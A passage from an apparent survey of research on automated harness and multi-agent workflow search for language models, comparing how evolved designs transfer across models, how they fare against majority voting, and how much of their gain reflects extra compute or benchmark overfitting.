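All five gains are positive, which is good evidence that the design wasn't useful only to GPT-5.4 high. Lin and colleagues' results fit poorly with their suggestion that weaker models rely more on the coordination built into the harness, while stronger models handle coordination without it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the most room to improve but gained the least of the three outside models. GPT-5.4 medium, which reasons less than GPT-5.4 high, also gained less.

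A second explanation from the same paper fits the GPT-5.4 results better. The search had tuned the limits on steps and time to GPT-5.4 high. At the xhigh setting, more runs exceeded the one-hour time limit, and the scoring counts those as failures. A design can therefore lose value when the model runs more slowly, even if the model's weights stay the same and its answers get better.

Another limitation is that Lin and colleagues tested every executor on the same 89 tasks they had used for the search. The design's long-term memory contains twelve lessons from those tasks, and adding the memory alone raised GPT-5.4's score by 5.6 points. Such lessons could help any model on the same benchmark. On a different benchmark, the full design improved GPT-5.4's score by only 0.4 points. The gains with other models may therefore come partly from knowledge of the 89 tasks.

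### A harness evolved for Qwen and used by Gemini

*Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2026), from Salesforce, includes a test with a much stronger executor and held-out tasks. The paper describes a search for harnesses for seven kinds of office and software work, including payroll audits, stock alerts and website management. During the search, the executor was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model. Gemini 3.1 Pro read Qwen's failures and proposed changes to the prompts, tools and control code. The search kept a change if it improved results on a small batch of tasks, then picked the winner using a separate validation set.

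Yu and colleagues then ran Qwen and Gemini in the plain harness and in the design evolved for Qwen. The table shows their success rates (%) on the held-out tasks, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Qwen, plain | Qwen, design | Gemini, plain | Gemini, design | Gemini's uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll audit | 13.9 | 81.7 | 97.4 | 97.0 | −0.4 |
| Budget approval | 67.5 | 87.6 | 97.2 | 93.2 | −4.0 |
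| Stock alerts | 16.7 | 76.7 | 51.7 | 94.4 | +42.7 |
| Anomaly detection | 0.6 | 89.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Browser automation | 38.4 | 97.3 | 88.7 | 100.0 | +11.3 |
| Website management | 0.0 | 43.3 | 71.1 | 85.6 | +14.5 |
| Code refactoring | 67.2 | 70.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 29.2 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 93.6 | +9.2 |

Gemini scored higher in the plain harness (84.4%) than Qwen did with the design (78.0%). Using the design with Gemini raised its score by 9.2 points, to 93.6%.

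Measured in points, the design lost about four-fifths of its value, since its uplift was 48.8 points for Qwen and 9.2 for Gemini. But Qwen had failed 70.8% of the tasks in the plain harness, and Gemini had failed only 15.6%. The shares of errors removed are

Qwen: 48.8 / 70.8 = 69%

Gemini: 9.2 / 15.6 = 59%

By this measure, the design was nearly as effective for the stronger model. The gain in points was smaller mostly because that model had fewer failures left to fix.

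However, that conclusion depends heavily on one task, stock alerts, which provided two-thirds of Gemini's total gain. On average across the other six tasks, the design still removed 68% of Qwen's errors but only 35% of Gemini's. Gemini gained an average of 3.6 points on those six.

#### What the changes did

The changes that the search made help explain the task-by-task results. For stock alerts, the search added a tool that lists the full product catalogue and an instruction to process every product that was running low. Neither model had such a tool in the plain harness, and both improved greatly once they had it.

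The browser harness gained instructions specific to its test environment: run the browser without a visible window, use local files, and write exactly the number of tests requested. Yu and colleagues describe these as conventions that a general-purpose agent cannot infer. The website harness gained a tool for submitting the final answer and notes on how to read figures in the site's administration pages. Gemini benefited from both sets of changes.

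Two tasks are clear cases of absorption. For anomaly detection, the search produced instructions for the whole procedure, from querying the data to uploading the report. These raised Qwen from 0.6% to 89.4%, but Gemini already scored 100% without them. The payroll harness included instructions for calculating averages and overtime, which added 67.8 points for Qwen and nothing for Gemini.

On budget approval, Gemini's failure rate rose from 2.8% to 6.8%. The standard errors over the three runs were half a percentage point or less, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance differences between runs. The harness for this task imposes an ordered plan and blocks some ways of reading the system's state. The plan may have replaced a better approach that Gemini would have chosen itself, but Yu and colleagues did not test this.

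Yu and colleagues measured how often each model used the changes. Gemini used each type of change in at least 93.6% of its runs. It followed the recipes for multi-step calculations in 94.2%, compared with 30.8% for Qwen. They take this as confirming that Gemini made real use of the design, but a model can use a design without benefiting from it. A model that would have done a payroll calculation the same way without a recipe can produce the same record as one that followed the recipe. Gemini scored 97.4% on payroll audits without the recipe, which suggests that it often didn't need one.

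The result is also harder to generalise because Gemini both proposed the changes and later used them as executor. The instructions it wrote may have suited it unusually well, and a design written by another model might have helped it less.

A smaller repeat of the experiment has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues searched again on website management, this time with Gemma 4, another small open-weight model, as executor. The design raised Gemma from 46.7% to 55.6% and Gemini from 71.1% to 81.1%. Gemini, the stronger model, gained slightly more points, and its errors fell by 35%, compared with 17% for Gemma. Because the test covered only one kind of task, it is weak evidence that stronger models gain more, but it shows that a design need not help the model it was found with most.

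### A test in which designs mostly failed to transfer

*VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. VERSE is a search method that lets the proposer try out a draft change on real tasks before submitting it. Wang and colleagues took ten designs they had evolved with a small model from a family they do not name, some using VERSE and some using other methods. They ran these designs unchanged with Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2. They evaluated each design three times on 108 recent software issues from SWE-rebench, a regularly updated collection of real GitHub problems.

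The designs' average gain across both models was close to zero. With DeepSeek, eight of the ten designs scored below the plain harness, and the average was 1.6 points lower. A different set of designs did no better in the same test on 89 command-line tasks, where Qwen averaged 1.8 points below its score with the plain harness. Most individual differences were small compared with the variation between evaluations, but the designs gave no general benefit.

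This result conflicts less with the Gemini result than it seems to, because the designs had added little for their original model either. Nine of the ten had added between 0.6 and 4.3 points on the same software tasks, while the design for Qwen in the Salesforce experiment had added 48.8. If a design adds three points for one model and half that for another, 108 tasks are too few to distinguish the smaller gain from zero.

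Neither of the new executors was stronger than the original one. In the plain harness, the original, an unnamed small model, solved 28.7% of the software tasks, while DeepSeek solved 28.1% and Qwen 13.9%. The experiment shows that designs can fail to transfer to models of similar or lower ability, but it doesn't test transfer to a stronger model.

#### The design that did transfer

The design that stood out came from HarnessX, an earlier search method, with VERSE's testing tools added. It raised Qwen3-Coder-480B's score from 13.9% to 21.0%, a gain of 7.1 points, compared with 3.7 points for the small model. To find out why, Wang and colleagues compared Qwen's runs on all 108 tasks with and without the design.

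In the plain harness, Qwen changed files by placing the new text inside a shell command. Characters such as quotation marks have special meanings in the shell, so a quoting mistake can break the command before the text reaches the file. The HarnessX design supplied an editing tool that didn't pass the text through the shell. It also included reminders to edit files and run tests, and fixes for two common errors in the environment.

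The design turned eight failures into successes. In all eight plain runs, Qwen's commands had failed on quoting errors before any patch was in place. With the design, Qwen used the editing tool on all 108 tasks, all eight edits succeeded, and the runs became shorter. By contrast, the design from the full VERSE method mainly corrected habits of the small model. It scored 12.7% with Qwen, 1.2 points below the plain harness.

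Wang and colleagues conclude that fixes for tool errors common to many models carry over, but not fixes for one model's habits. The command-line tasks give this some support. The agent does not pass its edits through shell quoting in those tasks, so the editing tool had no quoting errors to prevent, and no design produced a comparable gain. But the positive evidence comes from one design with one executor, and Wang and colleagues worked out the explanation after seeing the result.

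The same design added only 0.9 points with DeepSeek, which handled basic tool use better. If the next generation of models makes few quoting errors, an editing tool that prevents them will add little, even if it helped earlier models.

### What decides whether a component carries over

A component can help a new model only on tasks where that model still fails for the reason the component addresses. It can also interfere with tasks that the model would otherwise have completed. On a given set of tasks, the uplift of the old design is

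U(h1, M2) = share of tasks that h1 repairs − share of tasks that h1 spoils

As with self-reflection prompts, a better model gets fewer answers wrong, so a design has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that it could make wrong. With Gemini, there were almost no errors left for the payroll instructions to correct, and the budget harness made more right answers wrong than it corrected.

The components that kept working were mostly tools and facts that training cannot supply. The catalogue tool and the browser conventions helped Gemini, and the solved problems in the mathematics harness helped several models. But facts are specific to a task or environment, so a fact that helps every model on one task may be useless on another.

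The wording of a component doesn't reliably show whether it will help a stronger model. The browser conventions and the payroll rules were both written instructions, but Gemini benefited only from the browser conventions, because it could already work out the payroll rules on its own. A search based only on the weaker model's failures can't distinguish these cases, since both look like missing knowledge. Running the stronger model in the plain harness would show which instructions it needs.

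Lin and colleagues argue instead that tools, control code and memory carry over between models, while general advice in the system prompt does not. To support this, they added one part of their design at a time to the plain harness. Memory, tools and control code each raised the score by 2.2 to 5.6 points, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. They tested only GPT-5.4 high, the model used in the search, so the results don't show which parts would help another model.

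Further training can also disrupt a design that used to work. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on a mixture of Gemini's successful runs and its own, then ran it in the harness evolved for the original Qwen. The average fell from 78.0% to 63.1%. In one payroll audit, the original model checked its output once, as the harness instructed, and finished within 20 steps. The fine-tuned model produced the right figures but opened the same view 29 times and still had not submitted them after 78 steps.

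Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to a poorer fit between the harness and the model's way of planning. Planning errors rose by a similar amount when they trained and tested Qwen in the plain harness, so the fine-tuning may also have damaged planning more generally. In either case, the model kept the knowledge it needed for the task but did worse with the old design. A design may therefore not keep working after a model update, even within the same model family.

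### A different model is not the same as a later one

People deciding whether to keep a design usually want to know how it will perform with the next model, but most of the experiments tested designs on another model from roughly the same period. That is weaker evidence, because models released close together may share weaknesses that later training removes. For example, an editing tool could help every current model that struggles with shell quoting, then become unnecessary once developers train their models to edit files reliably. Testing the tool on a dozen models from the same period would not reveal this.

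A design's failure with another developer's model is also imperfect evidence that it will fail with a successor. A successor may keep much of its predecessor's behavior, while another developer may train its model to use tools quite differently. A design that fails with DeepSeek might therefore still work with the next version of the model used in the search.

The executors compare as follows. "Stronger" means a higher score in the plain harness on the tasks used for the transfer test.

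| Design found or selected with | New executor | Stronger? | Next generation from the same developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Yes | No |
| GPT-3.5 | Claude Haiku | No | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini | No | Newer, but from a different product line |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash | No | No |
| GPT-5.4 high | Qwen 3.6 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No | No |
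| Qwen3-Coder-30B or Gemma 4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | No |
| Unnamed small model | Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2 | No | No |

Of these five studies, only those by Hu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues moved a design to a different model that was clearly stronger on the same tasks. In both, the designs helped the stronger model on average. Hu and colleagues tested a direct step to a developer's next generation, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, on 60 puzzles in 2024. None of the other four studies, all from 2026, ran a design found with one general-purpose model on that model's direct successor.

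Among recent work, the *CHART* experiment comes closest to a direct test, but it compared training stages of one model, not successive releases. Researchers could run a direct test without a new search by taking an existing design and waiting for the next version of its executor. They could then compare how that version performs in the old design and in the plain harness, on tasks that the search never used.

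## What do earlier search methods find with newer models?

When an old design stops helping, a team can rerun the search with the new model. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, did this with six automatic methods, including Meta Agent Search (usually called ADAS in later papers), using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. The two design searches among the six almost never beat a majority vote over five answers from the same model. On one task, however, the researchers wrote a design themselves that the searches had not found, and it raised GPT-5's score from 57.0% to 96.5%.

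All six methods build multi-agent workflows, harnesses in which several model calls, each with its own prompt and role, pass text to one another. Meta Agent Search and AFlow each look for one workflow in advance and use it for every question. The other four choose or arrange agents separately for each question. DyLAN ranks a team of agents and keeps the best ones. MAS-Zero redesigns its workflow several times and has a verifier pick among the answers. MaAS and MAS-Orchestra each train a controller that decides which agents to call.

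### How AFlow searches

AFlow arranges complete workflows in a tree, with each workflow written as code. The root is a very simple workflow, such as a single call that takes a question and returns an answer. In each round, the program picks an existing workflow, favouring those with higher scores. The proposer reads that workflow's code and a record of which earlier changes helped or hurt, then writes one modified version, which becomes a new branch. The executor runs the new workflow on a small set of validation tasks, and the program records whether the change raised the score. The procedure adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which is used in Go programs, but scores workflows on real tasks instead of simulated games. Meta Agent Search gives the proposer its whole archive, whereas AFlow improves one chosen workflow at a time and can return to an older branch.

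AFlow also gives the proposer ready-made building blocks. The three in this study were a call with a custom prompt, a call that asks for step-by-step reasoning, and a vote. Each search ran for 20 rounds and tested every candidate five times.

### Five answers and a vote

Each model served as both proposer and executor, so every result comes from a new search. The benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions), HLE-Maths (very hard mathematics), SWE-Bench Lite (software issues), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over a fixed collection of documents) and a synthetic finance task. The searches used 32 validation tasks per benchmark, or 16 for finance, and the test sets had 166 to 588 tasks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

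| Benchmark | Model | One answer | Vote over five | Meta Agent Search | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-4o | 53.4 | 54.6 | 44.4 | 52.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-5 | 87.1 | 87.4 | 85.2 | 84.1 |
| HLE-Maths | GPT-4o | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| HLE-Maths | GPT-OSS-120B | 8.7 | 13.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| HLE-Maths | GPT-5 | 29.9 | 33.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |
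| SWE-Bench Lite | GPT-4o | 20.0 | 22.0 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| SWE-Bench Lite | GPT-5 | 43.9 | 57.1 | 27.2 | 39.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-4o | 64.5 | 67.3 | 57.2 | 59.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-OSS-120B | 68.7 | 70.4 | 56.2 | 66.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-5 | 83.3 | 83.9 | 67.6 | 75.8 |
| Finance | GPT-4o | 20.1 | 22.1 | 14.8 | 19.8 |
| Finance | GPT-OSS-120B | 18.9 | 26.1 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| Finance | GPT-5 | 48.5 | 57.0 | 20.2 | 56.9 |

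In these 28 comparisons, a searched design beat the vote once, by 0.7 points, tied twice and lost 25 times. No searched design beat a single answer with GPT-4o, but eight of eighteen did with the two stronger models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ran only once per test, AFlow beat the vote by 0.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and clearly lost on the other tests. AFlow scored zero on SWE-Bench Lite with Gemini, which looks more like a technical failure than a poor strategy.

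The searches also cost far more. With GPT-5 on GPQA-Diamond, the vote cost $46, AFlow $275 and Meta Agent Search $832. The totals for AFlow and Meta Agent Search include the one-off cost of the search, spread over only 166 questions. With more questions the cost gap would shrink, but the searches would still be less accurate.

Jwalapuram and colleagues made several choices that put the searches at a disadvantage. For the two baselines, they reported the best score observed across the different systems' entries. They also shortened some of the Meta Agent Search runs with GPT-5 to save money. The search ran for its full 30 rounds on GPQA-Diamond and 15 on HLE-Maths, and finished within about two points of the vote on both. On the other three benchmarks, it ran for ten rounds or fewer and finished 16 to 37 points behind. Because the tasks also differ, it is unclear how much a longer search would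 have helped.

Even a short search should have done better, though. Meta Agent Search normally starts with self-consistency in its archive, so a search that ranked its candidates reliably could have returned a design that scored about as well. On the finance task with GPT-5, it returned a design that scored 20.2%, less than half the score of a single answer.

### What the searches produced

Jwalapuram and colleagues inspected the 14 final workflows that AFlow produced with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Seven of them ran one custom prompt three times and took a vote over the answers, which is self-consistency with three samples. By the paper's count, four of the seven scored below the five-sample vote, though in the averages above AFlow trails that vote in 13 of the 14 cases, sometimes by a tiny margin. One of the seven was the GPT-5 workflow for GPQA-Diamond. Its three samples should cost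 less to run than five, so most of the $275 was probably spent searching for it.

Half the searches therefore rediscovered a technique from 2022. The building blocks made this likely, because a proposer that has two kinds of model call and a vote will often end up sampling and voting. A search could still have improved on the baseline by finding a better prompt, but in these cases the prompt evidently made little difference.

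Meta Agent Search, which could write arbitrary code, showed a similar tendency. On GPQA-Diamond, designs that included self-consistency averaged 82.19%, 1.34 points above the average for all designs. More specialised forms of coordination added almost nothing. With GPT-5, the validation score often peaked early in a run and then fell, which suggests that the highest scores were partly due to luck.

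This differs from the steady improvement that Hu and colleagues reported on the ARC puzzles. Jwalapuram and colleagues corresponded with them and confirmed that the original results came from running every candidate on the test set and keeping the highest score, which overstates the winner's ability. In the ARC transfer test, this mainly affects the GPT-3.5 scores, because Hu and colleagues used those scores to choose which designs to keep.

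### When scores stop telling designs apart

Jwalapuram and colleagues suggest that strong models make a search harder to guide. If a model solves most validation tasks with any design, good and bad designs score nearly the same. GPT-5 answers about 87% of GPQA-Diamond questions correctly with a plain prompt, so it would fail about four of 32 validation questions. A design that fixed a quarter of those failures would get one more question right, which could also happen by a lucky guess. Testing each design five times, as AFlow does, averages out some of the luck, but there are still only about four questions on which a design could improve the score.

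The direct evidence comes from the controller in MaAS. During training, the controller samples four workflows for each question and shifts probability towards those that do well. When all four are correct, they share the credit equally and differ only in cost. With GPT-5 on BrowseComp-Plus, the controller chose direct calls 74.2% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, where the options cost about the same, it spread its choices fairly evenly and seemed to have learned little. The paper reports these choices only for GPT-5, so it does not show that a weaker model would have given the controller a better signal.

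Saturation is also a possible explanation on only some of the benchmarks. With a single answer, GPT-5 still fails 70% of HLE-Maths and just over half of the finance tasks. That leaves plenty of room for a good design to improve the score, yet neither Meta Agent Search nor AFlow found one that clearly beat the vote. Where saturation is the problem, a team could make designs easier to tell apart by searching on harder tasks that the model sometimes fails.

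### The design that the searches missed

The finance task shows how much a search can overlook. Each question contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors, each of whom has one trade left to complete. The executor has to find the dates on which each investor could have completed that trade and still reached a target profit, then name the investor with the earliest or latest such date. Jwalapuram and colleagues built the task to suit several agents, since the calculations for different investors are independent.

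They also wrote a harness for it:

1. One call turns the question into a structured list of investors, targets and the rule for choosing the winner.
2. An ordinary Python program handles each investor separately and in parallel. An extractor agent finds the relevant trades and prices, and a calculator agent, which sees only those excerpts, works out the profit so far and the price still needed.
3. The program compares the resulting dates and picks the winner.

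This harness removed 92% of the errors that GPT-5 made with the five-sample vote and cost slightly more ($555 against $478). GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the cost. GPT-4o's score rose only from 22.1% to 22.6%, because it kept making retrieval and arithmetic mistakes within individual steps.

In the searches with GPT-5, the proposer probably never produced a working version of a design like the expert harness in its ten rounds, although Meta Agent Search could have written such a program. A weak signal cannot explain the miss, because the expert harness would be expected to raise the number of correct answers on the 16 validation tasks from about nine to about fifteen, a gain large enough to detect even in a noisy search.

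However, the people who wrote the harness also invented the task, and their harness follows the steps used to compute the correct answer. A proposer has to discover those steps from the questions. The gain also combines the effects of two changes, separating the investors' data and handing the final comparison to exact code. Jwalapuram and colleagues don't report results for a single agent that could write and run its own Python on this task, and such an agent might close much of the gap.

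Three results from automatic methods beat the vote on the finance task by a statistically significant margin. DyLAN gained 6.6 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 4.3 with GPT-5, and MAS-Orchestra gained 6.0 with GPT-5. They cost 1.9 to 5 times as much as the vote. None came from Meta Agent Search or AFlow, and no automatic method gained significantly with GPT-4o.

### Two claims about model strength

Jwalapuram and colleagues argue that multi-agent designs need a competent model to work at all, but that their advantage shrinks as models improve. Both can be true if the designs help most when a model has middling ability on a given task.

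Suppose a design splits a task into ten steps, all of which must succeed. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the tasks. At 95% per step it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. A weak model gains little from the design because some step nearly always fails, and a model that can do the whole task unaided gains nothing. On the finance task, GPT-4o seems too weak to gain much, while GPT-5 seems strong enough to benefit but not to do without the design. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-5 may have little left to gain. A later model could also do the finance task unaided, and the expert harness would then add little.

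The evidence better supports the view that these methods need a competent base model. The expert harness helped the two stronger models but hardly affected GPT-4o. On HLE-Maths, MAS-Zero raised GPT-5 from 33.9% with the vote to 38.2%, and DyLAN raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 26.2% to 32.1% in a single run. Jwalapuram and colleagues say that, among the standard benchmarks, only HLE-Maths showed significant gains. However, in their results DyLAN also scored 4.2 points higher than the vote on GPQA-Diamond with both GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini, although the GPT-OSS-120B gain is within the run-to-run variation.

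The most direct evidence that search loses value as models improve is that DyLAN's agents agree from the start about 70% of the time with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. When agents agree at once, discussion has little effect on their answer, even if they all made the same mistake. But the test scores do not show a steady decline. On average over the five benchmarks, AFlow trailed the vote by 5.1 points with GPT-4o and 6.1 with GPT-5. It trailed a single answer by 3.5 points with GPT-4o but only 0.8 with GPT-5. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, which dates from 2025, so these methods remain largely untested with the strongest models.

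*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some further evidence on competence. It compared six multi-agent workflows with a single agent on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require web research, files and tools. With GPT-4.1, three of the six beat the single agent. With Qwen3-32B, which scored lower as a single agent, none did. Each result comes from one run, so small differences mean little.

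Only one of the six, EvoAgent, involves a search, which evolves its agents' prompts. On a broader set of ten benchmarks with 3,302 tasks, EvoAgent with GPT-4.1 averaged 79.7% over three runs, against 76.7% for the single agent, and used 27% more tokens. It was ahead in every run, while the five hand-designed workflows all trailed. About two-thirds of its lead came from one benchmark, BBH, a collection of varied reasoning puzzles. On 30 competition mathematics problems, it scored 12 points below the single agent. On GAIA, it scored 36.4% against the single agent's 37.6% and used more than three times as many tokens. Fu and colleagues did not include a vote over repeated answers, so their comparison does not show whether EvoAgent would have beaten one.

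### One agent in place of several

The searched workflows usually call the same model in every role, so they may not need separate agents. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu, Koesdwiady and colleagues (2026) replaced the agents with one continuous conversation in which the model receives each role's prompt in turn, for example to plan, then write code, then review it. They prove that both versions produce the same distribution of outputs if every call receives the same text and a few other conditions hold.

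One conversation is cheaper because the system can keep the computation for text the model has already read, in what engineers call a KV cache. If Lₜ is the length of the text that the model sees at step t and ΔLₜ is the part added since the last step, the reading costs are roughly

separate agents: Σₜ Lₜ

one conversation: Σₜ ΔLₜ

With GPT-4o mini as the executor, AFlow's workflows averaged 78.9 points over six benchmarks when each role ran as a separate agent and 77.7 when all the roles shared one conversation. Most of the difference came from HotpotQA, a question-answering test, where the score fell from 72.1 to 68.4. In the shared conversation, each role's input includes everything the earlier roles wrote, and the extra text may have hurt performance. Sharing one conversation cut the estimated cost by about 35%, assuming ideal reuse of the cache.

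Xu and colleagues also built their own search, OneFlow, which follows AFlow's tree search but rewards low cost as well as accuracy. One model proposes a workflow and another reviews it to make it cheaper. When run as a single conversation, OneFlow's workflows averaged 79.4 points for less than half the cost of AFlow's. They also scored about the same as an AFlow workflow that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which averaged 79.5.

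These results are evidence against dividing the work among agents but not against searching, since the single agent still follows the steps and prompts that the search found. The same model with a plain step-by-step prompt averaged only 75.3. The five-sample vote did even worse, at 73.1, unlike in the study by Jwalapuram and colleagues. One likely reason is that Xu and colleagues ran every method at temperature 0, which makes repeated samples nearly identical, so voting rarely changes the answer. Their searches also had a stronger proposer, Claude Sonnet 4, and an older, weaker executor that may have benefited more from its instructions.

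### The old searches with a wider choice of edits

Most of this evidence concerns search spaces from 2024, in which the proposer mainly rearranges prompts and model calls. A search over a whole harness can also change the tools and the information that the executor receives, and it needs its own comparison at a matched budget. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a step toward that comparison. It applies Meta Agent Search, AFlow and a new method, KDLoop, to embodied agents, which control a robot or a simulated body. Every search started from a published harness, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 could edit the harness's code and read the logs of each attempt. The executor was GPT-5-mini for three of the four harnesses.

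The gains on held-out tasks were mixed:

| Starting harness | Plain score | Meta Agent Search | AFlow | KDLoop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT (navigation) | 39.4% | +5.1 | +6.6 | +5.6 |
| ExploreEQA (questions about a building) | 44.3% | no better design found | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| SmartWay (navigation) | 27.7% | −9.0 | excluded | +0.3 |

Only the MapGPT gains were statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues excluded AFlow's SmartWay design because it gave the agent the evaluator's measurement of the distance to the goal, which a real robot would not have. The fourth harness, VoxPoser, controls a robot arm. Meta Agent Search and AFlow each improved it by a little over three points, measured on the same tasks used for the search because there was no separate test set.

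When Zhou and colleagues added the edits to the starting harnesses one at a time, a few accounted for most of the effects. In AFlow's MapGPT design, ignoring small height differences when describing the surroundings added 5.2 points. The design's new decision rules had almost no effect, and its labels for past steps lowered the score by 3.6 points. KDLoop independently found a similar way to tolerate height differences. On two physical robots, KDLoop's version raised successes from 18 to 24 out of 48 attempts, which is encouraging but could be chance.

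Meta Agent Search's SmartWay design gained 4.0 points during the search but lost 9.0 on the held-out tasks. Most of that loss came from a vote over three samples, which lowered the score by 7.0 points when tested alone. Voting had been AFlow's most common discovery in the earlier study. The most useful edits here gave the executor better information about its surroundings.

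## How much of the gain is extra compute or benchmark fitting?

A searched design can score higher because it handles a kind of work better, calls the model more often, or exploits quirks of the benchmark. A team can get the benefit of extra calls without search by sampling several answers from the plain harness. Gains that come from benchmark quirks disappear when the tasks change.

Benchmark quirks can also make a design look more durable than it is. If the last option on a test is always correct, a model won't learn that from general training. A design that includes this fact could keep raising scores on that test as models improve, yet be useless for anything else.

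### Five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task

Searches usually use far more compute than the plain harness they are compared with. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind VERSE) gave every method the same budget of five attempts per task. It tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini as executors on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which corrects 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in the previous edition. All methods started from a harness with only a Bash tool.

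Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts and picks one. Sequential refinement shows the model a summary of its last attempt before it tries again. The design search, a version of the method by Lin and colleagues, revises one harness for all the tasks after each round of attempts. Wang and colleagues switched off the method's search for harnesses that others have already tuned to the benchmark. They also tried a search that revises the harness separately for each task.

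The table gives scores as percentages, averaged over the three models. The unit tests are programs that check whether a task is solved. "Any of five" counts a task as solved if at least one of the five attempts passes.

| Method | Without unit tests | With unit tests | With unit tests, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
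| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Design search | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Separate search for each task | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

Without unit tests, the model judged its own five samples, and sampling still helped all three executors. The design search lowered GPT-5.4's score from 75.3% to 69.7%, but it had no scores to work with and returned its last harness. A normal design search always has a scoring program, so this result mainly shows that searching without one is a bad idea.

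The 12-point lead of sampling with unit tests is also misleading, because sampling used the tests as an oracle to pick the correct answer out of the five. A developer with a new bug report rarely has the tests that will determine whether a fix is correct, so sampling would not reach 82% in ordinary use. The last column is the fairer comparison because it credits both methods for any success in five attempts. By that measure, changing the harness between attempts was no better than repeating the same one. The search trailed by three points, nearly all of it because of GPT-5.4 mini.

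The equal-budget comparison also leaves out reuse. Sampling takes five attempts on every future task, while a searched design can run once per task after the search. This advantage matters only if the design works on new tasks. To test this, Wang and colleagues searched on 45 tasks with unit tests, chose a harness using 10 more, and ran it on the remaining 34. Opus 4.6's score rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, GPT-5.4's stayed at 72.1%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell from 54.4% to 53.0%. The three-model average stayed at 63.2%.

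A team choosing between the two methods would compare this zero gain with the 4.1 points that sampling added when the model picked its own answer, though the figures come from different sets of tasks (34 and all 89). Sampling costs five times as much per task, but the cheaper search produced no improvement.

But the experiment was small. Each of the 10 validation tasks was worth ten points, so choosing among a handful of harnesses was close to guessing. Each of the 34 test tasks was worth 2.9 points, so a real gain of that size could have gone unnoticed. The search was also short, at five rounds. In the Meta-Harness log, the winning idea came in round seven, and Lin and colleagues ran ten rounds to gain 7.3 points on their search tasks. Wang and colleagues tried ten rounds in only one case, with Opus 4.6, and the longer search didn't help, with the held-out score going from 63.3% to 63.0%.

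#### What the search changed

The edits were sensible. The proposer told the agent to write its output early and to copy fragile files before changing them. When such advice stopped helping, the proposer added code that counts the remaining turns and blocks the agent from finishing while a required file is missing. None of these edits affected a stable core of hard tasks.

When each task was searched separately, the proposer mostly wrote down fixes for that task. In a task that required compiling a verified C compiler, it recorded which version of the Coq proof assistant to install. In a task that required counting tokens in a dataset, it added the dataset's columns to the prompt. A capable agent can find such facts during a single attempt, so recording them saves time but rarely turns a failure into a success.

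Wang and colleagues suggest that a better harness may do little to raise scores on Terminal-Bench. A shell and a short prompt are enough for most of the tasks the models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the models' own limits. Developers may also have trained their models on similar tasks. The same paper found large gains from harness search on long games with unfamiliar rules, so its negative result applies to benchmarks like Terminal-Bench, not to all agent work.

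### Dividing a gain into three parts

The Terminal-Bench study compares methods by their final scores. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, instead take a finished design and ask where its gain came from. For a plain harness h0 and a searched design h1, both running with the same model, the procedure is:

1. Measure the gain S(h1) − S(h0) on the search set. If a statistical test can't distinguish it from noise, stop.
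2. Build a compute-matched baseline, h0-scaled. If h1 makes ten times as many model calls, run h0 ten times per task and combine the results, for example by a vote. If h1 uses no more compute than h0, the baseline is just h0.
3. Build a neutralised design, h1-neutral. An AI agent reads the code and prompts of h1, looks for shortcuts that fit only the benchmark, and disables each one with the smallest possible change.
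4. Compute the three parts of the gain.

The formulas are

T = S(h0-scaled) − S(h0)

O = S(h1) − S(h1-neutral)

G = S(h1-neutral) − S(h0-scaled)

T is the part of the gain due to test-time scaling, O is the part due to overfitting, and G is the rest. A person checks the compute match and the list of shortcuts because both require judgement.

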